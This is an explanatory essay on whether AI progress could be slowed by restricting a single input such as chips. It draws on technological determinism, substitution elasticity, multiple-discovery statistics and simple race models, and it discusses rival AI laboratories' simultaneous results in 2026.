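# Overdetermined technological change: can AI be slowed by restricting a single input?

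## The claim that blocking one driver cannot stop a technology

An outcome is overdetermined when it would still happen, at about the same time, if any one of its causes were missing. A prisoner facing a firing squad of eight would die at the same moment even if one soldier had stayed home. Some people who build AI, and some who write about it, think much the same is true of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They argue that if one company were stopped, another would carry on, if chips were restricted, programmers would learn to do more with fewer, and if one country were held back, a rival would go ahead.

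The argument matters for policy because many practical proposals for slowing AI act on a single driver. They limit who may buy advanced chips, how large a training run may be, or what one country's laboratories may do. Such measures have drawbacks and achieve little if every driver has a substitute, but restricting a driver that has none might slow AI a great deal.

AI progress draws on six inputs. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of arithmetic that developers can do to train and run models, which they measure in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and works, and a better one reaches the same performance with less compute. Data are the text, images, recordings and practice tasks that a model learns from. Researchers think up new algorithms and decide which are worth testing. Electricity runs and cools the chips, and money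 pays for the other five inputs.

### The argument, premise by premise

The strongest recent version comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work, and their essay, which appeared in October 2025, ends with an invitation to apply for a job there. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, by banning one technology or pushing hard on another, and the water reaches the valley floor all the same, only later. Set out in steps (the numbering is not theirs), the reasoning goes like this:

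1. Prerequisites fix what people can invent, and in what order.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody makes the invention soon afterwards.
3. If a restraint blocks one inventor or one input, other inventors or other inputs make up the loss.
4. When a technology gives one group a large advantage, its rivals must adopt it or fall behind.
5. So a restraint can delay such a technology but cannot prevent it.

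The claim about prerequisites is the easiest to accept. People could not build telescopes before they could grind lenses, or light streets with electricity before they could generate it. To support the claim that invention quickly follows its prerequisites, Barnett and colleagues cite inventions that people made independently at about the same time, such as the telephone and the aluminium process, and similarities between societies that had no contact. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farming, cities on a grid, tax officials and a standing army, in a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues also give one example from AI, OpenAI's GPT-4. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips companies use to train AI, that enough compute to train a model of that level first became available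 around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago takes up the case of the Aztecs and points to the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that the region had no suitable draught animals. Drago doubts this, since people can push a barrow. A defender of the essay could answer that no neighbour with carts was pressing on the Aztecs before the Spanish came. That is probably fair, but it makes the argument depend on competition rather than on similar circumstances alone.

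The case against restraining AI rests on the premise that other drivers will replace a blocked one, which Barnett and colleagues never state outright. They rely on historical cases. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad, and industries grew up there anyway. Encryption software spread over the internet in the 1990s despite American controls. In both cases, information got past the restraint, and information can be copied without taking it from anyone. Foreign manufacturers could evidently build machines from a drawing. These cases don't show whether anyone can build an advanced chip from one, and much of the argument about AI depends on that.

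On competition, Barnett and colleagues argue that AI could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, so a nation that declined to use it would quickly fall behind. Nuclear power is an apparent counterexample, because regulation did hold it back in the United States. They respond that coal, gas and dams do the same job for about the same price, so the country lost little by giving up reactors. They think the real test is a technology with no equivalent, such as nuclear weapons.

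This answer confuses substitutes for a product with substitutes for the inputs used to make it. A restraint is easier to maintain when users can switch to another product, but easier to escape when producers can switch to another input. AI may well have no good substitute as a product, which would give people a strong motive to look for a way around any restraint, but this doesn't show that there is one.

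Drago also complains that the claim narrows as the essay proceeds. Near the start, the claim is that technologies in general emerge almost by themselves when conditions are right. By the middle, it covers only those that bring a quick and overwhelming advantage. He thinks this makes the claim unfalsifiable, because if a feasible technology stays undeveloped, its absence can be taken to show that its advantage wasn't decisive. This is a real danger, but a defender can avoid it by saying in advance which technologies will bring a decisive advantage and how soon, and then waiting. For AI, most people on both sides would already grant the advantage, but they haven't set a date.

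### Determinism before AI

Historians call this family of ideas technological determinism. The term covers two claims, that technology develops along its own path and that technology then shapes society. Only the first claim bears on whether anyone can slow AI.

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the classic statement of this claim in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He held that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage on a single avenue of advance. He offered three pieces of evidence, which he admitted were only suggestive. First, inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. Second, technology makes few leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to draw power from the atom in 1700. Third, scientists seem able to predict in general terms what technology will do twenty-five or fifty years ahead. He explained this pattern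 by two constraints, the stock of knowledge and what he called material competence. Building a steam engine requires some understanding of steam, but also a foundry that can cast large iron cylinders with tolerable accuracy, and Watt and Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit. Many industries must change together before one of them can use a new machine.

Heilbroner was more careful than his title suggests. He denied that a fixed sequence of discoveries lets anyone predict when they will happen, and he thought society strongly influences where technology advances. For example, interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but failed in both countries for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them and labour was expensive.

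The iron cylinder shows a tension in the modern argument. A prerequisite is something an inventor cannot do without, so the more strictly inventions depend on their prerequisites, the harder it is to believe that inventors can always replace whatever is missing. A foundry that could not bore an accurate cylinder could not compensate by knowing more about steam. Barnett and colleagues could reply that most prerequisites are too widespread for anyone to withhold. That is surely right for general knowledge, such as how lenses bend light, but less obviously right for a factory that only a few firms know how to build.

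Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection that reprints Heilbroner's article, credits it with renewing the debate over technological determinism among historians of technology. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, write that science and technology studies, the academic field most concerned, has "conclusively rejected" determinism, which they describe as the doctrine that technology alone shapes society. One can reject that doctrine and still agree with Heilbroner that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill.

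Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to lead work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to preserve what was sound in technological determinism. He published a typology of determinist claims in 2015 and discussed it again in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. One of the more modest claims is that people build political aims into objects, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards so that cavalry could charge rioters. Another is that large systems become hard to change, as with cities built for cars, which are expensive to rebuild. A third is that consequences nobody intended can change a society's direction. The most ambitious claims concern trends that continue for decades or centuries, whatever individuals want. Dafoe observed that scholars who study single decisions closely tend to find human choice, while those who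 study centuries tend to find a pattern, and he thinks each group may be right at its own scale.

Dafoe also proposed a mechanism for the pattern in the interview, which is that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that, in an old saying among critics of determinism, technology only opens. In his account, any one group may ignore a new technology until another group uses it to gain wealth or power, and the others then come under pressure too.

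Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together in one place and paid them a stipend not to make guns, until the skill was lost. The arrangement lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships that moved upwind without sails, demonstrated the cannon, and promised to come back with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and then Japan industrialised within a few decades. The case is good evidence for determinism because stronger outsiders ended the refusal, though only after two centuries. Japan was an island, as Dafoe's interviewer remarked, and a state on the open steppe would have had much less time. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, so the pressure behind the fourth premise varies with place and period.

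*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the same mechanism in writing about AI to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge argued that people would stop at nothing to be first to build superintelligent machines, because the winner stood to gain so much. Ten years earlier, he had declared the outcome more certain than the process that would lead to it. Fisher and Severini call this a strong view and contrast it with the weak view they find in the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the outcome is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. The weak view is more useful for thinking about restraint because it names conditions that a policy can try to change, such as the continued rise in the supply of chips. Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in the strong view reinforces itself, because people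 who are sure that somebody will build superintelligence have a reason to build it first.

### Three things "inevitable" can mean

A person who calls AI inevitable may mean that it will happen eventually, by a certain date, or in a certain form. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

The claim that a blocked technology will arrive some day is the hardest version to refute and the least useful. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years, as Drago notes, and engineers have since worked it out again. A determinist could count that rediscovery as support, but a claim with no time limit doesn't help a government decide whether to support a ten-year restriction on chips.

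Overdetermination, as defined above, requires that the outcome arrive at about the same time with any one cause removed. The stream in the valley does not fit this definition, because Barnett and colleagues grant that barriers delay the water. They conclude that nobody can prevent full automation, which is compatible with a delay of three months or sixty years. Readers who infer from this that there is no point in slowing automation are also assuming that the delay would be short or worthless.

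We can at least guess how long a delay would last in a particular case, as Dafoe did in the 80,000 Hours interview. Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe suggested that without them, companies would still have had a reason to develop it, because an assistant that ignores its instructions does not sell, but might have taken perhaps two years longer. The figure is offhand, but this is the right sort of answer because he identifies the missing cause, explains who would have stepped in and why, and estimates the delay.

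Whether the delay would be worth having is a separate question that depends as much on values as on facts. Barnett and colleagues think delay does harm because it postpones medical cures and material abundance. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist replying to them shares some of that worry but still thinks slowing down gives a society more time to adapt and prepare. The writer also responds to the image of the stream by pointing out that, although water runs downhill, there are lakes and glaciers miles above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years.

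That reply is strongest when it argues that an inevitable change can still take different forms. Britain was always going to lose its empire, the writer argues, because a small country could not keep paying to run a distant one. America broke away quickly, Canada and Australia separated gradually, and in India the end of British rule displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. All these countries became independent, but the differences in how it happened mattered enormously to the people who lived there. Barnett and colleagues do claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same way", and this claim about form is the boldest part of their essay. Simultaneous inventions do little to support it, because two people inventing the telephone in the same year is evidence about when it would arrive, but not about who would own the network.

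### Routes and chokepoints

Whether an outcome is overdetermined depends on how its causes combine. A route here is a set of inputs that together are enough to produce a technology. An input is a chokepoint if every available route needs it, so that removing it alone stops the outcome.

Suppose that three laboratories, A, B and C, can each build some new kind of AI, and that all three buy their chips from one supplier. If a government shuts one or two of the laboratories, any that remain can still build it, so no single laboratory is a chokepoint. The supplier is a chokepoint, because none of the laboratories can build the AI without its chips. A government would therefore have to shut either all three laboratories or the supplier to stop the AI from being built.

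Three teams may be within months of the same result and still all depend on one input, so restricting that input could stop all of them. If many inventors succeed just after some input becomes cheap, that is a hint that they were all waiting for it.

Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4 as an example of how soon an invention follows its last prerequisite. If they have the dates right, that prerequisite was compute, so compute determined the timing. Dafoe takes a similar view of earlier breakthroughs. He says the central ideas behind neural networks came long before they were of much use, and had to wait until computation was cheap enough. He adds that the breakthroughs could not have come much later, because by then any doctoral student could have afforded the experiments. He presents this as a reason to think the timing of AI was close to inevitable. That reasoning holds if compute keeps getting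 cheaper, but not if the price stops falling, because then students could not afford the experiments. Drago says that talent is the bottleneck in AI, so people who disagree about inevitability may also disagree about which input is scarce.

Two complications, the first of which is time, keep the example from settling anything about real chips. If a second supplier could start production in four years, shutting the first causes a four-year delay, so the definition needs a date for "available". An input can be a chokepoint this decade but not the next. Dates also matter for the laboratories. If A would finish in 2030, B in 2031 and C in 2035, closing A delays the outcome by one year, while closing both A and B delays it by five. The outcome is therefore close to overdetermined with respect to A, but far from it with respect to A and B together.

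Governments also seldom remove an input altogether, and usually just make it scarcer or more expensive. A laboratory left with a tenth of its chips can try to make up the difference with better algorithms or more researchers. A list of routes records only whether an input is present or absent, so it cannot show how well that would work.

### How well one input replaces another

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It describes how readily producers can replace one input with another when the first becomes relatively scarce. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, like two brands of flour. Below 1 they are complements, like flour and ovens. The standard way to put σ into a calculation is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

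F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is output, and K and L are the quantities of two inputs. In economics K usually stands for capital and L for labour, but here K can be compute and L the work of researchers. The coefficients of one half give the inputs equal weight. When K and L are both 1, output is 1 whatever the value of σ. At σ = 1 the exponent 1/ρ is undefined, so economists use the formula's limit as σ approaches 1, which is the square root of KL.

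If K falls to a tenth while L stays at 1, the loss of output depends on σ. When σ = 2, ρ is ½, so the formula averages the square roots of the inputs and squares the result. The square root of 0.1 is 0.316, the average of 0.316 and 1 is 0.658, and the square of that is 0.43, so output falls by 57%. When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the formula averages the reciprocals of the inputs and takes the reciprocal of the result. The reciprocal of 0.1 is 10, the average of 10 and 1 is 5.5, and 1 divided by 5.5 is 0.18, so output falls by 82%. The third column of the table gives the labour needed to return output to 1 while K stays at a tenth.

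| σ | Output with K = 0.1, L = 1 | Labour that restores output to 1 | Output with K = 0, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | no amount suffices | 0 |

Just after the cut, output at σ = 2 is a little more than twice what it is at σ = 0.5. The number of researchers needed to restore output differs far more. At σ = 2, where the inputs are good substitutes, fewer than three times as many are enough, while at σ = 1 it takes ten times as many. At σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 0.2, however many researchers are added. Adding labour shrinks its reciprocal towards zero, but the scarce input still contributes half of 10, which limits output to 1 divided by 5.

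The last column uses the term "essential input", meaning one without which output is zero, however much there is of the others. K is essential at both σ = 1 and σ = 0.5, but restricting it has different effects in the two cases. At σ = 1, more labour can offset any cut short of a total one. At σ = 0.5, tripling labour restores output if K falls to 0.6, but no amount of labour restores it if K falls to 0.5 or below. The effect of restricting compute therefore depends on how deep the cut is and how quickly the amount of other inputs needed to replace compute rises as the cut deepens, not only on the undisputed fact that AI needs compute.

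The same arithmetic gives the length of the delay. Suppose that a technology requires an output of 1, a restraint holds K at a tenth, and the supply of research labour doubles every year. The technology arrives a year and a half late at σ = 2 and a little over three years late at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, it does not arrive while the restraint lasts. Changing σ alone turns a modest delay into prevention. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about the value of σ, even among people who have never written it down.

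σ is usually higher over a long period than over a short one, because producers need time to adjust. A laboratory that suddenly loses nine-tenths of its chips can at first do little except choose which jobs to cancel. Within a year it can rewrite its software, hire people with different skills and switch to smaller models. Within ten years other firms may have built chip factories, or somebody may have found a training method that needs much less compute. Economists call this last response induced innovation, meaning invention aimed at saving an input that has become scarce or expensive. A restriction that seems to prevent a technology when measured over six months may therefore turn out to delay it by eight years. But more time does not guarantee that σ will rise above 1, because producers may learn to use less of an input without being able to replace it, as bakers can waste less flour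 but still need some to make bread.

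## What simultaneous discovery shows about inevitability

Barnett and colleagues' best evidence that inventions soon follow their prerequisites is the frequency of multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same finding or invention. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. If one member of either pair had died in childhood, science would have lost little time. To extend this claim to discoveries in general, we would need to know how many of them someone else was also close to making, which we can't learn from a collection of famous coincidences.

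### A list of twins

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the classic collection of some 150 cases of simultaneous discovery. The idea that different people independently make the same discovery was already old. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) pointed out that people had been arriving at this idea independently for centuries, and he found its main ingredients in Francis Bacon.

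Merton took the idea further than Ogburn and Thomas had, proposing in 1961 that every discovery is in principle a multiple, so that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, notes that this became known as Merton's Hypothesis. One argument for it, as the historian Brooke summarises it, is that scientists worry so much about priority because they know somebody else is close, and that a discovery credited to one person is usually one that others would have made if the winner hadn't got there first. Merton also cited Henry Cavendish, who left much of his work unpublished. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, other people later made many of the same discoveries without knowing of his.

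Cavendish's case is the better evidence of inevitability, because his unpublished results could not have influenced anyone. But historians most easily recognise an unpublished discovery when someone else has since made it, so cases like his will tend to make discovery look inevitable. Scientists' worry about priority mainly shows what they believe about their rivals.

The aluminium process, which Barnett and colleagues cite, is one of the clearest cases of simultaneous discovery. Aluminium is common in the ground but bound tightly to oxygen, and the pure metal was still expensive in the early 1880s. In February 1886, in a woodshed in Ohio, Charles Martin Hall dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and passed an electric current through it to separate out the metal. Paul Héroult patented the same process in France that April. Neither man knew of the other. Héroult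 applied for an American patent before Hall did, but American law then favoured the first person to invent over the first to file, and Hall could prove the February date.

Ogburn and Thomas list a third name, Cowles, beside these two. The Cowles brothers of Cleveland had also used electricity on aluminium ore, but their furnace made alloys of aluminium with copper, not the pure metal. Three parties made the invention if it is "getting aluminium from its ore with electricity", but only two did if it is "electrolysis in molten cryolite". Many entries on such lists have this problem, because the more loosely a historian describes a discovery, the more people count as having made it. Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn on the conservation of energy, a standard example with several claimed discoverers. Kuhn thought that they had not found the same thing, and that each had found some of the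 elements from which others soon put the theory together.

Even identical simultaneous discoveries, such as Hall's and Héroult's, can depend on the same earlier advance. Chemists had already used current from batteries to obtain aluminium in the 1850s, but at a price that kept it a curiosity. Dynamos made large currents cheap only in the 1870s. If either man had missed the process, the other would have supplied it within months, but without the dynamo it would have been no use. Whitty gives a similar example from mathematics. Around 1980, Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman separately proved a conjecture that had stood since 1926. Both relied on the same inequality from the 1930s, and a weaker result had pointed the way twenty years earlier. Whitty calls such a result an "unlocking idea".

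### The apples nobody picks

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested in the 1960s that chance alone would produce many simultaneous discoveries. Imagine 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach once, at random, for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Each person has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing a given apple, so the chance that everyone misses it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.368. No one therefore reaches for about 368 of the apples. One person reaches for each of another 368, two people for each of 184, three for each of 61, and four or more for each of the remaining 19. This pattern, called a Poisson distribution, arises whenever many independent attempts each have a small chance of hitting any one target.

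A historian's list of discoveries omits those that nobody made, which can make the support for Merton look stronger than it is. In the apple example, the list would contain the 632 picked apples, of which 264, or 42%, were picked by more than one person. It would omit the more than one-third of apples still on the tree. The pickers are also not all replaceable. If one of them stays home, there is a 37% chance that an apple only that person would have taken goes unpicked.

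In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, Simonton describes testing this model on real cases. In 1978 he found that a Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in how many discoveries had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on, in the collections of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. The same fit implied that a large proportion of possible discoveries had no discoverer, and he concluded that progress in science and technology is largely indeterminate. A year later he compared three explanations on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the age and then individual genius. Simonton (2004) treats chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity, with logic, genius and the spirit of the age helping or hindering it.

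A much larger study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used citation records for more than 40 million journal articles and a measure called the disruption index:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite an article but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. D is close to 1 when later researchers cite the article and stop citing its references. Li and colleagues interpret a high D as a sign that the article has displaced its most-cited reference as the answer to some problem, as light bulbs displaced candles. They count several articles that displace the same reference as a multiple discovery.

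Li and colleagues applied this to 12,564 disruptive and highly cited articles and found a long tail where Price's model predicts a Poisson distribution. A few references had far more displacers than chance would produce. The same shape appeared in Merton's 264 historical cases, in 1,434 that Simonton had collected, and in 880 from a database of protein structures. This seems to contradict Simonton, who had found a good Poisson fit for Merton's cases. The two results probably differ less than they appear to, because most multiples have only two or three discoverers, and the curves are close together in that range. The disagreement is about the rare cases with many discoverers. Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

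That conclusion does not follow, because all four collections include only discoveries that somebody made, so they can't show what share of possible breakthroughs people missed. The long tail of discoveries with many claimants actually weakens the case for inevitability in general, because crowding around some discoveries takes people away from the others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 apples are bright red, and that half of the pickers, no longer blindfolded, reach for those. The other 500 people reach among the remaining 900 apples. Each red apple now attracts five hands on average, and probably no more than one of the hundred is missed. But about 516 of the others are missed, so the total left on the tree rises from 368 to around 517.

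The citation method may also count false twins and miss real ones. In the sample that Li and colleagues checked, an article and the reference it displaced shared a field of research 62% of the time. That is forty times more often than chance would predict, but more than a third of the pairs had no field in common. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found that the index can hide a real multiple discovery if one twin paper cites the other. Every later paper that cites both then moves from a to b in the formula, and in the extreme case this single citation takes D from 1 to −1.

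It is even harder to tell from citations whether discoveries were independent. One example in *Is Science Inevitable?* is the structure of DNA, which Watson and Crick published in 1953 alongside a paper by Franklin and Gosling. Li and colleagues say Franklin and Gosling proposed the double helix independently. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's measurements and X-ray results before they built their model, and would have had a harder time without her work.

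### How often a rival gets there first

A better method is to start with all the projects in a field and count how many had a rival. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, collects studies that do roughly this. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Of those who replied, 63% said they had been scooped at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project when a survey reaches them, the chance over a whole project is about 2.5%. The 63% figure seems to support Merton, but it is compatible with this low risk per project, since a scientist who carries out forty projects, each with a 2.5% risk, has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

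Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data. Biologists who work out a protein's shape must normally deposit it in a shared databank before they publish, and the deposits stay confidential until publication. The databank therefore records when each team finished, including teams that came second. Of the proteins solved between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% had more than one independent discoverer. If all proteins were equally attractive, as Price's orchard model assumes, this would mean that biologists had solved only about 6% of the proteins available to them.

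Patents give a much lower rate. Until 2013, the US patent office settled competing applications for the same invention, such as Hall's and Héroult's, through a proceeding called an interference, which decided who had invented it first. Clancy counts 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014, against about 6.3 million successful applications from the matching years, a rate of 0.02%. He treats every decision as a true case of independent invention, which inflates the rate. But an inventor who finds a rival's patent in time will usually not apply, so the true rate of duplicated work must be higher than the rate of formal disputes.

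Clancy then asks how long the world would wait if the person with an idea dropped it. Suppose a project takes a year and carries a 2 to 3% risk that somebody else will publish first. If that risk stays the same in later years, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years is between 54% (0.97^20) and 67% (0.98^20). If projects take two years, the chance is 74 to 82%. So if the author of an ordinary paper dropped the idea, probably nobody else would publish it for at least twenty years. Clancy concedes that the assumption of constant risk may be wrong in either direction, because an idea may become easier to see as knowledge around it grows, or the field may move on.

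The Cold War offers a rough check, because it kept Soviet and American mathematicians largely apart for decades. Clancy cites George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who found that the two groups had developed quite different specialities. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on problems of that kind. So a large and talented community can miss something for twenty years while another has it. But Clancy could not find clear signs that the reunion transformed American mathematics, so the Americans may have found the most important results themselves.

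There is good evidence that important ideas have more potential discoverers. Hill and Stein used facts available before work began, such as whether a protein occurs in humans, to predict how many citations its structure would earn. More teams worked on the promising proteins, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on structures with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. If an important idea has a 10% chance each year of finding another discoverer, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years is 12%. Clancy concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are fairly robust, but that the details of less central ones are not.

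He thinks the fragile ideas are those that matter a great deal but did not look promising beforehand, because few people work on them. Thousands of well-paid people are trying to make AI models more capable, so many of them are probably pursuing any improvement that already looks worthwhile. But if some necessary step looks unpromising today, most of them may be working on other things. People who think AI progress is inevitable usually assume that no such steps remain.

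### What losing one discoverer costs

Merton pointed out that lists of simultaneous discoveries show which scientists succeeded but not how many others tried and failed, so we don't know how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if a government decided duplicated work was wasteful and funded only one team per problem, a discovery could become "anything but inevitable". His account of inevitability required an "appreciable number of investigators", a condition that people who cite him often omit.

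A simple model shows how much that number matters. Suppose n teams are working on a problem independently, and each has the same constant chance of solving it, at a rate of λ (lambda) a year. If λ is 0.1, a team working alone takes ten years on average. The rates of independent teams add together, so the first solution arrives after an average of 1/(nλ) years. If somebody removes one team at the start, the average wait becomes 1/((n − 1)λ). The delay is the difference between the two:

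1/((n − 1)λ) − 1/(nλ) = 1/(n(n − 1)λ)

| Teams (n) | Average wait, λ = 0.1 | Wait with one team removed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 3 years 4 months | 5 years | 1 year 8 months |
| 5 | 2 years | 2 years 6 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 1 year 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

The delay from removing one team shrinks roughly with the square of the number of teams. Going from two teams to five cuts it by a factor of ten. With a single team, the formula gives no finite delay, because removing that team leaves nobody to make the discovery.

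The delays in the table are averages over two cases. With five equal teams, there is a four in five chance that the removed team would not have been first, and then removing it changes nothing. If it would have been first, the world waits another two and a half years on average for one of the other four. One-fifth of two and a half years is the six months in the table. A government that closes a laboratory today doesn't know who would have won, so it should expect the six-month delay, whereas people who ask what would have happened without Einstein are removing a known winner and should expect the longer one.

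Clancy's 10% a year fits the same scheme if we treat it as the combined rate of all the remaining teams. The average wait is then ten years, as in the first row of the table after one of the two teams has gone. So even an idea with good backup by the standards of ordinary science could arrive many years late if its most likely discoverer stopped.

Real teams are seldom equal. Merton thought of a scientific genius as equivalent to many lesser scientists who would between them eventually have made the same discoveries. In the model, a genius is a team with a high rate. Suppose that five laboratories have a combined rate of 0.5 a year, as before, but the leader contributes 0.3 and the other four 0.05 each. The average wait is still two years. Without the leader, it is five years, a delay of three years compared with six months when the laboratories were equal. The number of laboratories is therefore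 a poor measure of how much backup exists unless we also know how far the others are behind the leader.

### Twin results from rival AI laboratories

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the same theorem, VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The permanent is calculated like the more familiar determinant, except that it only adds where the determinant sometimes subtracts. Computers can find determinants quickly, but the two proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, and specialists had long known how much a solution would matter,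 so it was an obvious target.

If the proofs were independent, closing either company's mathematics project would have delayed the theorem by less than a day. Few discoveries on the 1922 list had a backup that close. The simple model also makes such a short gap unlikely. If each laboratory had been on course to finish in about a month, the chance of the second succeeding within a day of the first would have been only about 3%. Something must have brought the dates together. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to release it when a rival does, so the release dates are a poor guide to when the proofs were found. It is also likely that both companies' models became strong enough for problems of this kind at around the same time, after people had tried and failed to prove the theorem for more than four decades.

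Whitty had expected computerised proof to make simultaneous proofs even rarer than heavy mathematical machinery does. He observed that when a proof needs such machinery, only a small circle can use it, and its members coordinate their work. Frontier AI is heavy machinery in his sense, since very few organisations have it. But those organisations compete, and each uses its models on the problems that would bring the most credit.

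The 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, are a more doubtful case of simultaneous discovery. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity,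 unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. That result is different from OpenAI's, so here too it is debatable whether the two groups discovered the same thing.

If OpenAI's account is right, two teams were approaching the problem separately, and either could have stopped without much loss. If Buckmaster's is right, the method came from one source, and removing it would have held back both results. We can't tell from the published proofs which account is right, because a researcher can take an idea from a rumour and develop it in an entirely original way, and the finished proof will look the same as if the idea had been the researcher's own.

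The dispute also shows how closely connected the rival laboratories are. Buckmaster was working with an employee of one company while using a product of the other. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Almost all leading language models use the transformer design, which Google researchers published in 2017, and staff at OpenAI and DeepMind together wrote one of the founding papers on learning from human preferences. The companies buy chips from different designers, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones. The companies have also trained their models on much of the same published text, including the literature on permanents and fluids.

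Some of this sharing makes the laboratories better backups for one another. An engineer who changes jobs can bring along knowledge of what worked, and anyone can use a published method. If one company closed, its staff would probably join the others and speed up their progress, so the delay would be shorter than the formula gives. But sharing can also make the rivals look more independent than they are. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. DeepSeek could see from o1 that the approach worked, which is valuable to know when experiments are expensive. The gap between a leader and its followers measures how fast they can follow, and without OpenAI the world might have waited much more than four months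 longer for such a model.

Which restraint would slow the laboratories most also depends on what they share. With five equal and independent laboratories and λ at 0.1, closing one adds six months to the average wait. If all five instead stay open but lose part of a shared input, such as chips, and this halves each one's rate of progress, the average wait doubles from two years to four. A government would have to close three of the five laboratories to cause at least as long a delay.

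## What happened when an input or an invention was taken away

Losing half of a shared input halves everyone's progress only if nothing can replace it. Substitutes are hard to predict, but whole countries have lost important inputs before, mostly in wartime. Economists have also tried to estimate what the United States would have lost if nobody had invented the railroad.

### America without railroads

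The shift of American freight from boats to railroads in the nineteenth century shows that railroads were cheaper than canals, but not by how much. In 1851–52 boats carried about six times as much freight as railroads, while in 1889 railroads carried about five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, pointed out that if two carriers do much the same job, a small difference in price is enough to move nearly all the traffic to the cheaper one. The traffic figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the view, which historians long took for granted, that railroads made the American economy of the time possible.

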